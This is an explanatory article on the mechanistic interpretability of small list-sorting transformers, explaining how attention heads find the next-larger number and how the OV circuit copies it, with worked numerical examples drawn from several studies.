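# How small trained transformers sort a list by attending to the next-larger number

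## What is the sorting task, and what are the parts of the model that solves it?

A list-sorting transformer is a small neural network that learns from examples to write a list of numbers in increasing order. In the example [7, 5, 12, 3, SEP, 3, 5, 7, 12], the shuffled numbers come first, followed by a separator (SEP) and the same numbers in order. To write each number after the first, the trained model attends from the number it has just written to the smallest number in the shuffled list that is larger, then copies that number to its output.

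Transformers are the networks behind today's large language models. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out, from a trained network's weights, what the network computes. Sorting is a convenient test case because the right answer is always known and one layer is enough. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) compares such models to the simple organisms that biologists study in the hope of learning about complicated ones. That hope rests on the hypothesis that networks of very different sizes settle on similar mechanisms, so findings about a sorting model may not apply to a chatbot.

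### The task

A transformer's input is a sequence of *tokens*, items from a fixed vocabulary. In a sorter, each number is one token, and so is the separator, SEP. Most of the later work uses a design that Callum McDougall released as a public puzzle in October 2023. Its vocabulary is the numbers 0 to 50 and SEP, 52 tokens in all. The tokens are arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input marks 7 as smaller than 12, and the model has to learn the order of the numbers from training examples.

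The *unsorted half* is the input list before the separator, and the *sorted half* is the output after it. The *current number* is the one the model has just output, from which it makes its next prediction. The *next number* is the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one.

The model predicts the next token at every position, but training uses only some of these predictions. In the example, the right prediction at the separator is 3. At the 3 after the separator it is 5, and at the next two positions it is 7 and 12. Training ignores predictions inside the unsorted half, because the next item of a shuffled list can't be predicted, and at the last position, because nothing comes after it. With ten numbers, a sequence has 21 tokens, and training uses ten of the predictions. For each of these, the training procedure computes a cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as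 the probability the model gives the right token shrinks, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

During training, the sequence already contains the correct sorted half, so a wrong prediction at one position does not affect the next. When the trained model sorts a new list, it adds each number it predicts to the sequence and starts the next prediction from that number, so a mistake can affect later predictions.

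When no number repeats, the current number and the unsorted half determine the next number, so the model doesn't need to count how many numbers it has already written. This fails when numbers repeat, because the right output after a 5 may be another 5. At the separator, there is no current number yet, so the right output is the smallest number in the list.

### From tokens to a prediction

Each token enters the network as a vector, its *embedding*, which is 96 numbers long in McDougall's design. The embedding matrix $W_E$ stores these vectors, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The vector at each position is called the *residual stream*. Later parts of the network take it as input and add their results to it, so the original embedding is still in the sum at the end. Many transformers also add a *position embedding*, a vector that depends only on the token's place in the sequence.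 Without it, a 7 in first place and a 7 in third place start as identical vectors.

Information moves between positions through *attention heads*. A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and gets a *query*, a *key* and a *value*, each 48 numbers long in McDougall's design. The query comes from the position where the model is making its prediction. Keys and values come from the positions that it can draw on. The dot product of a query with a key is the *attention score* for that pair of tokens, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into *attention weights*, which are positive and sum to 1:

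$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of the token at position $j$, divided by the square root of the head's size to keep the scores in a workable range. As an invented example, suppose the current number is 5, the scaled scores of 7, 12 and 3 are 4, 2 and 0, and every other token scores far lower. Softmax then gives 7, 12 and 3 weights of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Adding the same amount to all the scores would leave the weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between them.

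A *causal mask* removes every later position from the sum. At the 5 in the sorted half of the example, the head can draw only on 7, 5, 12, 3, SEP, 3 and 5. Without the mask, the model could copy each answer from the position to its right instead of learning to sort. The mask also ensures that any number a head attends to that is larger than the current number is in the unsorted half, because the visible part of the sorted half ends at the current number and contains nothing larger.

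The head then averages the values, weighted by the attention weights. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, turns this average of 48 numbers back into a vector of 96, and the network adds it to the residual stream. If a layer has two heads, they run in parallel and the network adds both results to the stream. Finally, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the residual stream into one score, called a *logit*, for each possible output. The output with the highest logit is the prediction.

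Most transformers also have an *MLP* in each layer, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. An *attention-only* model leaves it out, which makes the model much easier to analyze. The only steps between the embeddings and the logits that are not plain matrix multiplication are then softmax and, in some of the sorters, *LayerNorm*, which rescales each vector to a standard size.

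### The QK and OV matrices

Because so much of the computation is matrix multiplication, the weights of a head collapse into two tables. Urdshals and Urdshals define them as

$$QK = W_E\,W_Q\,W_K^{T}\,W_E^{T}, \qquad OV = W_E\,W_V\,W_O\,W_U.$$

The superscript $T$ means that rows and columns are swapped. A row of $W_E$ times $W_Q$ is the query of one token, and a row of $W_E$ times $W_K$ is the key of another, so each entry of the *QK matrix* is the attention score for one pair. Each row corresponds to a possible current number, and each column to a number that the head could attend to. When the current number is 5, where the head attends depends on how the entries in row 5 compare across the columns of the numbers present in the list. The separator's row determines where the head attends for the first output. Comparing entries down a column is much less informative, because softmax works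 on one row at a time and adding a constant to a whole row has no effect.

Each row of the *OV matrix* stands for a number that the head attends to, and each column stands for a possible output. An entry is the amount that full attention to the row's number adds to the logit of the column's number, so a negative entry lowers that logit. Large positive entries on the diagonal mean that the head copies the numbers it attends to, so that attention to 7, for example, raises the logit of 7.

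The two tables fit together in a single expression. For a one-layer attention-only model with current number $c$, and with LayerNorm and position embeddings left aside, the logits are

$$\text{logits} = W_E[c]\,W_U + \sum_{h}\sum_{j} a^{h}_{j}\;OV^{h}[t_j].$$

The first term is the embedding of the current number, which passes directly through the residual stream to the output. The second sums the OV rows of the visible tokens $t_j$ over every head $h$ and position $j$, weighting each row by the attention computed from row $c$ of that head's QK matrix. Any sorting that a model of this kind does must come from these terms.

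Both tables simplify the model by omitting position embeddings, any constant terms in the weights, and LayerNorm, which rescales the vectors before they reach the head. A pattern in the tables is good evidence of what the weights do, but only a test on the whole model can show that the omitted parts don't matter.

Each table in McDougall's design has 52 rows and 52 columns, but a head cannot set all 2,704 entries independently. Its queries, keys and values are only 48 numbers long, which limits the rank of each table (the number of independent patterns from which its rows can be built) to 48. This restriction is mild with 52 tokens but becomes severe when the vocabulary grows and the vectors stay the same length.

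### The models that researchers have taken apart

Two teams took up the problem within a week of each other. Benjamin Qi and Ziqian Zhong trained their sorters at a machine-learning bootcamp from 16 to 19 January 2023, after finding the idea in a list of open problems in interpretability. Their models have about 15,000 parameters. One sorts ten numbers from 0 to 9, which can repeat, and another sorts ten distinct numbers from 0 to 14. A third uses a different format, in which every position attends to every other and there is no separate sorted half. The output at position $p$ of the input must then be the number that belongs at position $p$ of the sorted list. (Their name for the separator is MOS.)

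Bagiński and Kolly entered *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* in a hackathon that Alignment Jam (2023) ran from 20 to 23 January. They trained one-layer attention-only models on lists of distinct numbers, varying the number of heads, the list length and the vocabulary size.

McDougall's puzzle followed in October. McDougall gave readers a trained model with two heads and LayerNorm and challenged them to reverse-engineer it completely, including lists on which it fails. McDougall, whose AI Alignment Forum name is TheMcDouglas, published the solution on 2 November in *Mech Interp Challenge* (2023). Urdshals and Urdshals later trained many models of the same design to study how the two heads develop, varying the number of heads, the training settings and the lists.

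In the newest study, *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026), Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues gave their models two layers instead of one, with one head each, and kept the MLPs. They left out position embeddings because they wanted to test the models on lists longer than any in training, and a model that encodes absolute positions learns nothing about positions beyond the training length. Their vocabulary was also much larger, usually 256 numbers but 128 or 512 in some experiments.

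| Study | Date | Layers | Heads per layer | List length | Number range | Repeats | Position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and Zhong, first model | Jan 2023 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0–9 | yes | yes |
| Qi and Zhong, second model | Jan 2023 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0–14 | no | yes |
| Qi and Zhong, third model (no causal mask) | Jan 2023 | 1 | 1 | 1–10 | 0–9 | yes | yes |
| Bagiński and Kolly | Jan 2023 | 1 | 1 or more | fixed in each run, varied between runs | varied | no | – |
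| McDougall's challenge, extended by Urdshals and Urdshals | Oct 2023, 2025 | 1 | 2 (1–4 in the extension) | 10 (others in the extension) | 0–50 (wider in the extension) | no | – |
| Gatmiry and colleagues | Oct 2026 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 1–256 | no | no |

It is easy to rule out that a model of McDougall's design has just memorised its training lists. There are about 12.8 billion ways to choose ten numbers from 51, and Urdshals and Urdshals trained on 150,000 lists, which cover at most one set of numbers in 85,000. They also checked that no training sequence appeared in the validation data. Memorisation is harder to rule out for Qi and Zhong's distinct-number model. Ten numbers from 15 give only 3,003 sorted lists, and training ran for thousands of batches of 1,024 lists each, so the model probably saw every one of them. Perfect accuracy therefore proves little, and the argument against memorisation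 has to come from the weights, as Qi and Zhong's does.

### How far apart the numbers lie

A *gap* is the difference between two neighbouring numbers in the sorted list. In the running example, the gaps are 2, 2 and 5. The gaps that are common in training affect how a sorter divides the work between its heads and which lists it gets wrong.

Suppose that the list holds $k$ distinct numbers, drawn at random from $n$ consecutive values. Pick one pair of neighbours in the sorted list. Their gap is at least $D$ exactly when the $D-1$ values just above the lower number are all absent from the list. Now delete those $D-1$ values and close up the line. What is left is a choice of $k$ numbers from $n-D+1$ values, and since putting the deleted values back recovers the original list, there are exactly as many lists of the one kind as of the other. Dividing by the number of all possible lists gives the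 chance of a gap of at least $D$:

$$P(\text{gap} \ge D) = \frac{\binom{n-D+1}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ items from $n$. Setting $D=2$ and subtracting from 1 gives the chance that the gap is exactly 1, which simplifies to $k/n$.

The mean takes even less work. The $n-k$ values missing from the list fall into $k+1$ slots: one below the smallest number, one above the largest, and $k-1$ between neighbours. By symmetry each slot holds $(n-k)/(k+1)$ of them on average. A gap is one more than the number of values missing inside it, so

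$$\text{mean gap} = \frac{n-k}{k+1} + 1 = \frac{n+1}{k+1},$$

which is also the formula that Gatmiry and colleagues use.

For ten numbers out of 51, the mean gap is 52/11, or about 4.7. The most common gap is 1, at 10/51 or about 20%, and wider gaps are progressively less likely. About 32% of gaps are 6 or more, 9% are 11 or more, 2% are 16 or more, and 0.35% are 21 or more. The sample list in *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, an earlier post on the same design, sorts to 4, 6, 8, 14, 15, 16, 27, 41, 47, 48. Three of its nine gaps are 1 and two are above 10, which is fairly typical.

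A training set of 150,000 such lists contains 1.35 million gaps. About 265,000 of them are gaps of 1, and fewer than 5,000 are 21 or wider. Those wide gaps are spread over many pairs of numbers, so the training signal for any one long jump is weak.

The gaps change a great deal from one setup to another:

| Numbers drawn | Where | Mean gap | Chance of a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from 15 | Qi and Zhong, distinct numbers | 1.5 | 67% |
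| 20 from 51 | Urdshals and Urdshals, longer lists | 2.5 | 39% |
| 10 from 51 | McDougall's design | 4.7 | 20% |
| 16 from 256 | Gatmiry and colleagues, training | 15.1 | 6% |
| 10 from 201 | Urdshals and Urdshals, larger vocabulary | 18.4 | 5% |

The formula agrees with the studies' reported figures. Urdshals and Urdshals give mean gaps of about 4.7, 2.5 and 18.3 for their three datasets. In the lists of ten numbers from 15, the widest possible gap is 6, and the formula gives each of the nine pairs of neighbours a 1 in 3,003 chance of having it. Nine of the 3,003 possible sorted lists therefore have such a gap, which matches Qi and Zhong's count.

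List length affects the gaps as strongly as vocabulary does. If a model trains on lists of 16 numbers drawn from 256 and then has to sort 128 numbers from the same range, the mean gap falls from 15.1 to 2.0 and half of all gaps are 1. At 256 numbers, the list contains the whole vocabulary and every gap is 1.

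## How does attention find the next number?

When the current number is 5 and the list is [7, 5, 12, 3], the head has to put most of its attention on 7. Row 5 of the QK matrix determines where the attention goes, and the same row has to work for every other list that contains a 5. It works if it gives very low scores to all numbers that are not larger than 5, and gives the larger numbers scores that fall as the numbers grow. The next number in the list then always has the highest score.

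Qi and Zhong give the same rule, a filter followed by a minimum, for their distinct-number model.

### Why the model needs no record of its output

A transformer can't remove numbers from its input as it sorts them. Someone sorting a hand of cards can keep looking for the lowest card because each card they lay down leaves the hand. But at the 5 in the sorted half of [7, 5, 12, 3, SEP, 3, 5], the head can still attend to two 3s and two 5s, so a search for the smallest number would find 3 again. A conventional program that couldn't change its input might keep a list of the numbers it had already used.

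The filter makes such a list unnecessary. No number in the visible sorted half is larger than the current number, and each has the same value as its copy in the unsorted half. A single comparison with the current number therefore excludes both copies of every number the model has already output, wherever they are in the sequence.

This simple method doesn't let the model go back for a number it has skipped. If the model wrote 12 straight after 5, the filter would exclude 7 from then on, so 7 would never appear in the output.

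The filter also has to suppress more tokens as the output grows. Suppose that the current number is the $i$-th smallest in a list without repeats. The filter should then suppress $2i+1$ tokens: the $i$ numbers in the sorted half, their $i$ copies in the unsorted half, and the separator. In a list of ten, that is 3 tokens at the first number and 19 at the ninth, where only one larger number remains.

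### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented. Let the current number be 5, and let the scaled score of a number $k$ be $-(k-5)$ if $k$ is larger than 5. Every other token, including the separator, scores −10. For the list [7, 5, 12, 3], softmax gives these weights:

| Token | Copies in view | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ for each copy | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | −2 | 0.135 | 99.2% |
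| 12 | 1 | −7 | 0.0009 | 0.7% |
| 3, 5 and SEP | 5 in all | −10 | 0.00005 | 0.2% in all |

The head attends almost entirely to 7, the correct answer. If the 12 is replaced with an 8, which scores −3, the weight on 7 drops to 73%, and 8 takes nearly all of the rest. 7 is still correct and its score is the same, but the next-highest score is now much closer to it.

Softmax makes a token's weight depend on the other tokens in the context, even though its score depends only on the pair of tokens being compared. If the 7 is removed from the original list, the next number after 5 is 12. The score of 12 is still −7, but its weight rises from 0.7% to 80%.

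Without this competition, the head would act as a fixed table of pairwise associations, in which each number in the list adds a set amount of support for itself. When the current number is 5, a 12 would receive the same support whether or not the list also contained a 7. But 12 is the right answer only when the 7 is absent, so the model has to compare the candidates with one another. In principle it could do this at the output, if smaller numbers received more support and the highest total won, but that would only move the competition to a later step. In a transformer with softmax attention, the comparison begins inside the head.

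In the example, the rule doesn't apply when the current number is 12, because the list contains nothing larger. All nine visible tokens score −10. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so these equal scores give each token a ninth of the attention. This does no harm, because the list is finished and training ignores the prediction at that position.

Wide gaps are a more serious problem. With these invented scores, a number ten above the current one scores −10, the same as the tokens that the filter should exclude. If the next-larger number is eleven or more above, it scores lower than those tokens. Lowering the filter score or making the ranking scores fall more slowly with distance would allow for wider gaps, but the slower fall would make close numbers such as 7 and 8 even harder to separate.

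### How steep the ranking has to be

For two tokens with scores $s_a$ and $s_b$, the denominators cancel and the ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{a_a}{a_b} = e^{\,s_a - s_b}.$$

A score difference of 1 therefore gives a ratio of about 2.7 to 1, which is the 73% to 27% split in the example. A 99 to 1 split between two candidates requires a difference of $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. If the candidates are neighbouring values such as 7 and 8, the score has to fall by 4.6 from one value to the next. If they are five apart, a fall of 0.92 per value is enough.

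The same formula shows how far the filter has to lower the scores of the tokens it excludes. At the ninth number of a list of ten, 19 excluded tokens compete with the correct answer, and each has to score at least $\ln(19 \times 99)$, or about 7.5, below it for the answer to get 99% of the attention. At the first number, only 3 tokens are excluded, and a gap of 5.7 is enough if the other candidates take a negligible share.

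In McDougall's design, the row for current number 0 has to rank the numbers from 1 to 50. If the score drops by 4.6 with each successive number, it would fall by about 225 from 1 to 50. In the QK matrix, before dividing by the square root of the head size, the drop is about 1,560.

Scores of this size require large weights, and several features of the training work against that. One is *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the training data keep pushing it back up. Qi and Zhong used it, as did Urdshals and Urdshals. In models with LayerNorm, the vectors that enter the head also have a standard size, so larger scores have to come from the head's own matrices rather than from larger embeddings. The benefit of a steeper ranking also shrinks as the predictions improve, because the loss is already close to zero when the right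 token has a probability of 99%.

This account fits a result from Urdshals and Urdshals, whose two-head model trained without weight decay reached the lowest loss in their study, although its QK and OV matrices looked noisier. The lower loss could have come from sharper attention, stronger copying or both.

A transformer can also sort correctly with much less than a 99 to 1 split in attention. Its output depends on how the head copies numbers as well as on the attention weights, and the copying can still produce the right answer when two close numbers share the attention.

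### Why the filter is harder to build than the ranking

Because an attention score is a dot product, the ranking alone needs only one of the 48 entries in the head's query and key vectors. Suppose that this entry of the key falls steadily as the number grows, and that the query has the same positive value there for every current number. Smaller numbers then score higher in every row of the QK matrix.

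However, a head with only this ranking would attend to the smallest number in the list at every step. After writing 3 and 5, it would go back to 3. The filter has to outweigh the ranking for every number up to the current one, which is harder when the ranking is steeper. If the ranking fell by 4.6 per value and the current number were 49, the number 0 would start 230 ahead of the correct answer, 50. The filter would have to cancel that lead and add a margin in favor of 50.

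The reversal also has to happen at a different place in each row, between 5 and 6 when the current number is 5 and between 30 and 31 when it is 30. A perfectly sharp reversal would require a table with one value above the diagonal and another everywhere else. For 51 numbers, such a table has a rank of about 50, slightly more than the head's maximum of 48.

A much simpler table shows what goes wrong when the head has too few entries to work with. Let $c$ be the current number, and let $m$ be a fixed distance at which the score should peak. Give the query the two entries $2(c+m)$ and $-1$, and give the key the two entries $k$ and $k^2$. Their dot product is

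$$2(c+m)k - k^2 = -(k-c-m)^2 + (c+m)^2.$$

The last term is the same for the whole row, so it doesn't affect the softmax. The remaining terms form a hump that peaks at $m$ above the current number and falls off on both sides. With $m=1$, the number directly above the current one gets the highest score, as it should. But the current number and a number two above it are equally far from the peak, so they get the same score. Moving the peak to $m=3$ lets every number up to five above the current one outscore it. But a number three above would then score higher than a number one above, which is the wrong ranking.

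A trained head has far more than two entries available, so it can form a much sharper edge. The hump still shows that the current number is the hardest token to exclude, because it lies right next to the values that should score highest and the head's input always contains two copies of it.

### What happens at the separator

The correct output at the separator is the smallest number in the list, so the separator's row of the QK matrix has to rank every number in the vocabulary without excluding any. This is the only row where simply preferring smaller numbers is correct.

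We can also treat the separator as a number just below the bottom of the range. If the vocabulary starts at 0, the separator stands for −1, and the smallest number larger than −1 is the smallest number in the list. The distance from −1 to that number follows the same distribution as the gap between any two neighbours, because the counting argument about deleted values applies to it unchanged. Short distances are therefore common and long ones rare for the separator's row, as they are for the other rows.

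The separator's row gets more training than the average number's row, though. Every training list includes one prediction from the separator and nine from numbers, which are spread over the 50 values that can have a larger number after them. One pass through 150,000 lists therefore uses the separator's row 150,000 times and the average number's row about 27,000 times.

McDougall's solution describes the separator as attending to the smallest number, but the published analyses examine the separator's row of the QK matrix less closely than the other rows. Qi and Zhong left the separator and the start-of-sequence token out of their plots of the matrix. Urdshals and Urdshals excluded the first sorted number when they counted how often training used each part of the matrix. The models' accuracy shows that the first output is right, but it doesn't by itself show that the attention scores in the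 separator's row fall smoothly from 0 to 50.

### What the trained weights look like

The most direct evidence for the rule comes from Qi and Zhong's distinct-number model, which has one head, no MLP and no LayerNorm. They computed a QK matrix for each position where the model makes a prediction, placing the other token of each pair at the start of the unsorted half. They then shifted each row by a constant so that its highest score was 0, which leaves the attention unchanged and makes the rows easy to compare.

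At every position, the matrix was roughly upper-triangular. Scores were high above the diagonal, where the attended number is larger than the current one, and much lower on and below it. This pattern is the filter. Within the upper triangle, smaller numbers generally scored higher, which is the ranking, although it was only approximate.

The plots cut off all scores at −99, which gives an idea of how strong the filter can be. Dividing −99 by the square root of 56 gives about −13.2, so a token at the cut-off gets at most two millionths of the weight of the top-scoring number in its row. Even 19 such tokens together would take a negligible share of the attention.

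Qi and Zhong also plotted the actual attention weights for the numbers 0 to 9 in order, and these matched the rule. Every gap in that list is 1, so the closest competing number is always the next value up, which leaves the ranking the smallest margin between it and the correct number.

### The current number outscores numbers six or more above it

The matrices depart from the rule in one respect: in a given row, the current number scores higher than numbers six or more above it, although the filter should have given it a lower score than all of them.

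Qi and Zhong point out that this makes sense for numbers seven or more above the current one. No gap in their lists is wider than 6, so a list with such a number must also contain one in between, which the head can attend to instead. Training never requires the head to give the distant number the most attention.

The next number is exactly six above the current one only when the five values missing from the list are the five between them. This happens in nine sets of numbers, which have the form [0, 1, …, $x$, $x+6$, …, 14] with $x$ from 0 to 8. The anomaly could cause an error only in these nine of the 3,003 possible sets.

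The input with the highest loss was a shuffled version of [0, 6, 7, …, 14]. When the model has written 0 and has to predict 6, the context contains two copies of 0, and both probably get higher attention scores than 6. If so, less than a third of the attention goes to 6.

The model nevertheless sorts all nine sets correctly. Qi and Zhong think this is most likely because the model saw all of them in training. If every set was equally likely, each one came up about 1,700 times. Training could therefore have corrected these cases, but this doesn't show which weights make the correction. One possibility is the direct path from the current number's embedding to the output, which could lower that number's logit enough to cancel the misplaced attention.

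Training would also leave the scores themselves as they are, because the nine awkward steps have little effect on the average loss. The finished model's average loss was 0.0006. The 3,003 sets require 30,030 predictions, so even if the model gave the right token a probability of only 13.5% at each of the nine steps, they would add just 0.0006 to the average. A small change to a score in the common part of the row can easily change the loss more.

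The invented scores in the worked example have the same weakness at a distance of ten, where a larger number's score falls to the level of the filter. In the trained model, a larger number's score drops below the current number's score at a distance of six, the widest gap possible in training. The head therefore ranks numbers correctly at the distances it needs nearly all the time.

### Evidence from the other sorters

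Bagiński and Kolly found the same two parts in their attention-only models. The models attended to numbers in the unsorted half that were greater than the current one, and gave more weight to those closer to it in the ordering. The pattern was clearest with a single head, while models with more heads developed more complex algorithms.

They also trained models with no attention layer, which are a useful baseline. Such a model has no access to the list, so it must predict from the current number and any position embedding. Its best guess is one more than the current number. In McDougall's design, that would be right about 20% of the time, because 20% of gaps are 1. To do better, a model needs attention to identify which larger values are in the list.

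Urdshals and Urdshals summarize the solution in McDougall's two-head model as each number attending primarily to the nearest number slightly larger than itself. They trained a one-head version of the same design, and it also showed the expected pattern, with a band of high scores just above the diagonal of the QK matrix and low scores below it.

The difference between this band and the full triangle in Qi and Zhong's model is what one would expect from the gaps between neighboring numbers in the sorted list. With ten numbers from 51, a gap can be as wide as 42, but wide gaps are rare in training. The part of each row just above the diagonal decides almost every prediction, so training does little to order the scores far from the diagonal correctly.

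Urdshals and Urdshals illustrate the ranking with a list whose sorted half contains 10, 12 and 15. When the current number is 10, the low score on the diagonal keeps the head from attending to 10 itself. The choice between 12 and 15 then depends on the difference between their scores in row 10 of the matrix. If scores fall linearly as the numbers grow, this difference is three times the fall per value. With 13 in place of 15, the difference would be a third as large, making 12 harder to separate from its rival. The straight line is a simplification they use for the argument. In their two-head model, scores in some areas far above the diagonal are nearly flat or rise as the numbers grow, but less than 1% of the steps from one number to the next in the training data fall in those areas.

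The agreement between these studies is somewhat more convincing because the models differ in vocabulary size, number of heads and whether they use LayerNorm. Some of Gatmiry and colleagues' two-layer models sort without using their second attention layer, and in these the first layer similarly attends most strongly to the next number and partly to larger ones. In all of these models the filter appears more reliable than the ranking, at least over the distances that are common in training. The ranking can fail even at short range. McDougall found that when three numbers are close together, the smallest often attends more to the largest than to the middle one, yet the model still predicts the middle one.

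## How does the attended number become the output?

Once the head attends to 7, the model still has to raise the logit of 7 above the logits of all other numbers. It does this mostly through the OV matrix. If all the attention is on 7, the head adds row 7 of that matrix to the logits, so it copies 7 if the largest entry in that row is in column 7.

### Each number raises its own logit

Qi and Zhong tested for copying in their distinct-number model by calculating the logits each number would produce if the head attended to it alone. The largest values were on the main diagonal, so each number mainly promotes itself. Because the calculation included the constant terms that the OV matrix leaves out, and the model has no LayerNorm, these values are what the head would add to the logits, apart from the effect of position embeddings.

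Urdshals and Urdshals also describe the OV matrix in McDougall's design as a copying circuit, with higher values on the diagonal than off it. However, some models with several heads include one head whose OV diagonal is negative.

The height of the diagonal affects how confident the model is. As an invented example, suppose full attention on a number adds 10 to its logit and nothing to any other. With full attention on 12, the logit of 12 is 10 and the other 50 logits are 0, so 12 gets a probability of 99.8%. If only 60% of the attention is on 12 and the rest goes to a token that adds nothing, the logit drops to 6 and the probability to 89%. The model still predicts 12, but the loss is higher.

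A head that divides its attention between two numbers can produce the wrong output even if the largest entry in every row is on the diagonal. In another invented table, attending to $s$ adds $-(o-s)^2$ to the logit of output $o$. Every row peaks on the diagonal, so the head copies perfectly when it attends to one number. But if it puts 45% of its attention on 22 and 55% on 24, the logits of 22, 23 and 24 are −2.2, −1.0 and −1.8, so the model outputs 23, which isn't in the list. In general, a model with this table outputs the whole number closest to the attention-weighted average of the attended numbers. Whether a real head copies correctly when its attention is divided depends on the entries next to the diagonal.

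### When three numbers lie close together

When a list contains three close numbers $x < y < z$ and $x$ is the current number, the head often attends more to $z$ than to $y$, yet the model still predicts $y$. This attention pattern makes such lists look like good candidates for the failures that McDougall asked readers to find in *Mech Interp Challenge: October*, the 2023 post that set the puzzle. In the solution, McDougall credits Vlad K, whose submission McDougall judged the best, with noticing the pattern and working out why the predictions are still correct.

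These cases are common. Take "close" to mean that the three numbers span at most four, as 20, 22 and 24 do. The counting method used for single gaps also works for two neighboring gaps, and gives the chance that they are $d_1$ and $d_2$:

$$P(d_1, d_2) = \binom{n-d_1-d_2}{k-2} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For ten numbers out of 51, the six combinations with $d_1+d_2 \le 4$ add up to about 17%. A list of ten contains eight sets of three neighbors, so the average list has 1.3 close triples, and 150,000 training lists have about 200,000. A model that regularly got these triples wrong could not sort whole lists reliably, and training provides many chances to correct such errors.

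According to McDougall, attending to a number raises its own logit and those of slightly smaller numbers, and lowers those of slightly larger ones. Since $z$ is slightly larger than $y$, attending to $y$ raises $y$'s logit a lot and lowers $z$'s a little, while attending to $z$ raises $z$'s logit a lot but also raises $y$'s.

To see how much difference this can make, suppose that attending to $y$ adds 10 to $y$ and −2 to $z$, and that attending to $z$ adds 10 to $z$ and 6 to $y$. These values are invented. If $y$ gets a share $p$ of the attention and $z$ gets the rest, the logits are

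$$\text{logit}(y) = 10p + 6(1-p) = 6 + 4p, \qquad \text{logit}(z) = -2p + 10(1-p) = 10 - 12p.$$

$y$ has the higher logit when $16p > 4$, that is, when it gets more than a quarter of the attention. With 45% on $y$ and 55% on $z$, the logits are 7.8 and 4.6, so the model outputs $y$. If each number raised only its own logit, the logits would be 4.5 and 5.5, and the model would output $z$.

McDougall's summary gives the direction of the two side effects but not their size, and claims only that $y$ can win when $z$ gets slightly more attention. The effects don't need to be as large as in the example:

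| Attending to $z$ adds to $y$ | Attending to $y$ adds to $z$ | Attention that $y$ needs | Prediction at 45% on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | $z$ |
| 0 | −2 | 45.5% | $z$ |
| 2 | −2 | 40% | $y$ |
| 6 | 0 | 28.6% | $y$ |
| 6 | −2 | 25% | $y$ |

With these values, raising the lower number matters more than lowering the higher one. The same calculation is somewhat less certain for McDougall's trained model, because LayerNorm rescales each token's vector separately before the head uses it. The sizes of the entries in rows $y$ and $z$ of the OV matrix may therefore not be directly comparable.

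If the filter works, lowering the logits above an attended number is a harmless side effect. The head then attends only to numbers larger than the current one, and the right answer is the smallest of these, so it can't be larger than any attended number. The same holds at the separator, where the answer is the smallest number in the whole list.

The side effects may also compensate for imprecise attention. A head whose scores can't rise sharply just above the current number may give its highest score to a number a few places further up, as the hump-shaped scores do when they peak three above the current number. When two candidates are close, the head then tends to attend to too large a number, and the OV matrix lowers the prediction to correct for this. It can't simply shift every copied number down by one, because when the head attends to a single number, the model has to output exactly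 that number.

### What stops a number just below the answer from winning?

If attending to $y$ also raises the logits of the numbers just below $y$, the current number $x$ gets some of that increase. So does any number between $x$ and $y$, even though it isn't in the list.

The boost shrinks with distance, and this can be enough to keep them from winning. Extend the invented example so that attending to a number adds 10 to its own logit, 8 to the number one below, then 6, 4 and 2, and nothing further down. It adds −2 to every number above. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be 20, 22 and 24, with 45% of the attention on 22 and 55% on 24:

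| Output | Added by attention to 22 | Added by attention to 24 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (current number) | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| 21 (not in the list) | 3.6 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| 22 (next number) | 4.5 | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| 23 (not in the list) | −0.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 24 | −0.9 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

The second-highest score now belongs to 21 rather than 24, but 21 cannot outscore 22, however attention is divided between 22 and 24. Attention to either of those numbers boosts 22 more than 21. The same is true of attention to any number above 22 that is close enough to boost 22 at all. If the boost always falls with distance, the smallest attended number outscores every number below it, and only larger numbers can outscore it.

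The totals give 22 a probability of about 82%, which corresponds to a loss of 0.2. Urdshals and Urdshals report lower average losses, between 0.02 and 0.04, for the parts of the QK matrix that determine nearly all predictions in their two-head model, so a trained head probably has larger differences between its entries than this example does. Doubling every entry would raise the probability of 22 to 98% without changing the order of the outputs.

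This protection depends on the filter. Attention to $x$ adds 10 to the logit of $x$ and lowers the logit of $y$, because $y$ is just above $x$. If a share $q$ of the attention goes to 20 and the rest to 22, the logit of 20 is $6+4q$ and the logit of 22 is $10-12q$, so 20 wins once it gets more than a quarter of the attention. These are the same formulas as for $y$ and $z$, but here the side effects make the wrong number more likely to win.

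Two copies of 20 are in view, so each needs only 12.5% of the attention to reach that threshold. To prevent this, the filter has to keep the scaled score of each copy at least $\ln 6$, about 1.8, below that of 22. If each number raised only its own logit, a difference of $\ln 2$, about 0.7, would be enough. A head with these side effects can therefore tolerate more attention to numbers that are too high, but less to the current number.

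Urdshals and Urdshals give the example of a list with 10, 12 and 15. The OV matrix would copy 10 just as it copies the other numbers, but they say the zero on the QK diagonal suppresses it. A score of zero doesn't prevent attention by itself, because softmax turns every score into a positive weight. The zero suppresses 10 only if the scores of the larger numbers are well above zero.

### The direct path from the current number to the logits

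The current number's embedding also reaches the logits directly, without passing through the head. This direct path adds row $x$ of the table $D = W_E W_U$ to the logits. The lead of $y$ over $x$ is then

$$(D_{x,y} - D_{x,x}) + \sum_j a_j\,\big(OV[t_j, y] - OV[t_j, x]\big).$$

In the example with attention leaking to 20, the sum is $4 - 16q$. If the direct path put 22 ahead of 20 by another 4, the current number would outscore 22 only with more than half of the attention, instead of more than a quarter.

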